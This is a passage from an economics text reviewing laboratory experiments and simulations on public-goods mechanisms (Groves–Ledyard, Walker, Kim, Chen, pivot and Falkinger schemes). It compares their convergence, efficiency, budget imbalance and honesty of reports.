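In theory, play under the Groves–Ledyard rules settles down only if γ, the penalty for straying from the others' average, is large enough.

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested this with four groups of five students. A unit of the public good cost 5, and the efficient amount was five units. Each group played 25 paid rounds with the penalty parameter γ set to 1 and about as many with γ = 100. Two groups started with the low penalty and two with the high one. Chen and Plott used the full rules and paid for every round, whereas most earlier experiments had either used simplified rules that balanced the budget only in equilibrium or paid subjects only if they all agreed.

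| | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average amount provided | 4.70 | 4.91 |
| Rounds with exactly five units | 28% | 47% |
| Equilibrium messages | 38% | 80% |
| Best replies to the previous round | 40% | 80% |
| Efficiency | 91.1% | 97.7% |

The stability condition from the gardener example, applied to the subject whose marginal value fell fastest, requires γ to exceed 6.75. A stricter condition, under which everyone's best message rises when the others raise theirs, requires 18. The higher penalty meets both conditions and the lower one meets neither. If everyone at γ = 1 had chosen their best message given the previous round's messages, errors would have grown by about 40% a round, changing direction each time.

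Play at γ = 1 was unstable but did not diverge. One reason is that many subjects seem to have responded to the average of earlier rounds rather than only the last one, which dampens overcorrection. Best replies to the average of all earlier rounds account for 52% of the messages, against 40% for best replies to the previous round alone.

Efficiency stayed above 90% because the budget balanced. Chen and Plott point out that one person's penalty is another's gain, so a poor message hurts the group only if it changes how much of the public good is provided. Providing four or six units instead of five lowers the group's gain by only 4.4 from a possible 110.

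A very high penalty also creates inefficient equilibria. Subjects sent whole numbers, and at γ = 100 each subject's best reply is close to the average of the others' numbers. Everyone sending 0, 1, 2 or 3 is therefore an equilibrium, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 units, and only 5 is efficient. The groups mostly reached the efficient equilibrium, perhaps because dividing five units equally among five people is an easy guess. A group that did not know roughly how much it wanted could get stuck at a wrong amount.

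Arifovic and Ledyard (2011), in *A behavioral model for mechanism design*, examined penalties between these extremes. They simulated people who keep a stock of possible messages, occasionally try new ones and copy those that would have paid well in the last round. As γ rises, the time the simulated groups take to reach equilibrium first falls and then rises. Experiments with groups of five people at the California Institute of Technology showed the same pattern.

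In *Individual evolutionary learning with many agents*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2012) found that simulated groups converged fastest when γ was about 50, between the two theoretical thresholds of 30 and 80 for the values they used. The groups also reached equilibrium at γ = 1, so passing a threshold is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. This fits the conclusion that Chen and Gazzale (2004) recount from earlier experiments, that mechanisms converge when each person's best message rises with the others' messages.

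### Five mechanisms side by side

Healy ran the broadest comparison, testing five mechanisms with four groups of five Caltech students each. Every group played 50 rounds. Subjects knew only their own values, and an on-screen calculator let them try out messages before choosing one. The public good cost 100 a unit, and the efficient amount was 4.81 units.

| Mechanism | Budget | Amount in equilibrium | What the groups did |
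| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary contributions | Balanced | 1 | Settled near equilibrium, with far too little |
| Equal cost shares, anyone can add units | Balanced | 6 | Did not settle, and provided too much |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 100 | Balanced | 4.81 | Settled near equilibrium |
| Walker | Balanced | 4.81 | Did not settle, and the amount swung widely |
| Pivot mechanism for variable amounts | Surplus | 4.81 | Came closest to the efficient amount |

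The pivot mechanism was the most efficient, followed by Groves–Ledyard, even though Healy counted the pivot taxes as waste. In theory, nobody loses by taking part in Walker's mechanism, but in 38 of the 50 rounds the subjects' payoffs were not significantly higher than if they had kept their money and provided nothing. In four rounds they were significantly lower.

Healy found that subjects' messages were close to best replies to the average message from the previous five rounds. This pattern predicts more accurately than equilibrium theory where the groups would settle. It also explains why the Groves–Ledyard groups settled near equilibrium and the Walker groups did not.

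The values Healy chose favour the pivot mechanism. If all five subjects are honest, its taxes come to about 12 out of a gain of 486, so balancing the budget could save little. Healy warns that the ranking could change with other values. A close yes-or-no decision, where pivot taxes take half the gain, would be a harder test of the mechanism.

Under the pivot mechanism, only 54% of reports were fully honest, rising to 59% in the last ten rounds, and no group had all five members tell the truth in any of the 200 rounds. Each subject had to report two numbers, and many combinations lead to the same amount as the true pair. Most dishonest reports were close to one of these combinations, so the groups made nearly efficient decisions without revealing their values.

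### Three routes to Lindahl prices

Since Walker's mechanism fails, perhaps a group should accept an unbalanced budget before it reaches equilibrium to make the equilibrium stable. Van Essen and colleagues tested this by comparing Walker's mechanism with Kim's and Chen's, which balance the budget only in equilibrium. Nine groups of three students played 40 rounds under each mechanism. The efficient amount was nine units, which gave the group a gain of 243.

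In Kim's mechanism, each person requests an amount and predicts the total, and pays a penalty if the prediction is wrong. Chen's version also charges each person for the others' errors. In this experiment, its prices reacted 21 times as strongly to the messages as Kim's did.

These stronger reactions steer people towards equilibrium, but they also increase the budget imbalance that prediction errors cause. If the group provides nine units and everyone predicted ten, Kim's rules collect 19.5 too much and Chen's collect 403.5 too much. If everyone predicted eight, Kim's rules collect 16.5 too little and Chen's collect 352.5 too little. A prediction error of one unit can create an imbalance larger than the public good's value to the group.

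The table gives averages per round. The gain is the value of the public good minus its cost, and the imbalance is the size of the surplus or deficit.

| Rounds | Walker: gain | Kim: gain | Kim: imbalance | Chen: gain | Chen: imbalance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 137 | 134 | 92 | 69 | 2,038 |
| 11–20 | 56 | 150 | 72 | 204 | 875 |
| 21–30 | 25 | 188 | 54 | 190 | 994 |
| 31–40 | 100 | 186 | 43 | 189 | 947 |

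Chen's subjects sent messages closest to equilibrium, and from the second block of rounds on, their groups chose the amount well. But in the last 20 rounds, the imbalance averaged five times the gain. Subjects earned six cents per experimental dollar in one randomly chosen round, so the average imbalance was worth about $58, while the largest possible gain was worth less than $15. A research budget can cover that imbalance, but three neighbours using the mechanism would have to cover it themselves.

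Van Essen and colleagues count any imbalance, surplus or deficit, as a cost. By this measure, Kim's mechanism did better than Walker's in the last 20 rounds, with about 139 against 63. In the first ten rounds, however, Walker's groups kept 137 and Kim's only 42. Over all 40 rounds the averages are 99 and 80, a much smaller difference. Whether imbalance is worth tolerating therefore depends on how long the group will use the mechanism, since a group building a single bridge cannot wait for play to settle, as a group hiring a gardener every week might.

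Lindahl prices are supposed to leave nobody worse off, but in the last 20 rounds about 5% of subjects were worse off under Kim's rules, 30% under Walker's and 40% under Chen's. None of the mechanisms reached the Lindahl payments, which were 36, −18 and 90 for the three subjects. Actual payments differed from these by an average of 30 under Kim's rules, 97 under Walker's and 408 under Chen's.

### Rewards for giving more than average

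Falkinger's scheme is simpler because people only choose how much to give. Without it, contributions tend to start about halfway between the free-riding level and the efficient level, then fall. Healy describes an early experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott in which payoffs dropped from 50% of the maximum in the first round to 9% by the fifth.

Falkinger, Fehr, Gächter and Winter-Ebmer found in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods* that contributions quickly moved a long way towards the efficient level when people were rewarded for giving more than the others' average and taxed for giving less. Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004) compared a scheme of this kind with one in which people can subsidise each other's contributions. Both raised contributions, but theory predicted the average contribution well only under the reward-and-tax scheme.

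Predicting the average is enough for a group of similar people. But when the neighbours valued the footpath differently, the scheme led Ana to overspend, so if people in such a group behaved as predicted, money would be wasted.

### From the laboratory to the neighbours

Subjects in these experiments could not refuse to take part. In Chen and Plott's groups, one subject lost 1 on every unit of the public good. When everyone sent the same message and the group provided five units, this subject also paid a fifth of the cost and so lost 10 a round. Chen and Plott gave every subject starting money to cover such losses. Cal, who is in a similar position with the gardener, would have no such payment and might refuse to take part.

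The stakes were also small. Healy's subjects earned 40 to 50 cents a round. In 94% of outcomes in the last 12 rounds of the pivot mechanism, no subject could have gained more than five francs of laboratory currency, worth less than a cent, by changing their report. People may think harder when a bridge costs them thousands of dollars. Chen and Plott's results suggest this, since subjects chose best replies more often when the higher penalty made mistakes more expensive. But subjects knew exactly what each unit was worth to them, whereas Ana has to work out what a shorter walk is worth before she can report it.

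Large groups are the hardest to test. Arifovic and Ledyard simulated the Groves–Ledyard rules in large groups built by copying a small one. They found that the time to reach equilibrium stays the same if the penalty, γ, grows in proportion to the group's size. If five people converge in ten rounds with γ = 50, a hundred people converge in ten rounds with γ = 1,000.

The simulated people have an advantage over real ones, though, because they respond even to the flat payoffs that Muench and Walker found in large groups. With 100 people and γ = 1,000, someone who values the last unit at $3 more than their share of its cost gains only about half a cent a round by sending the best message instead of copying the others' average. A computer program will always send the best message, but most people would probably just copy the average.
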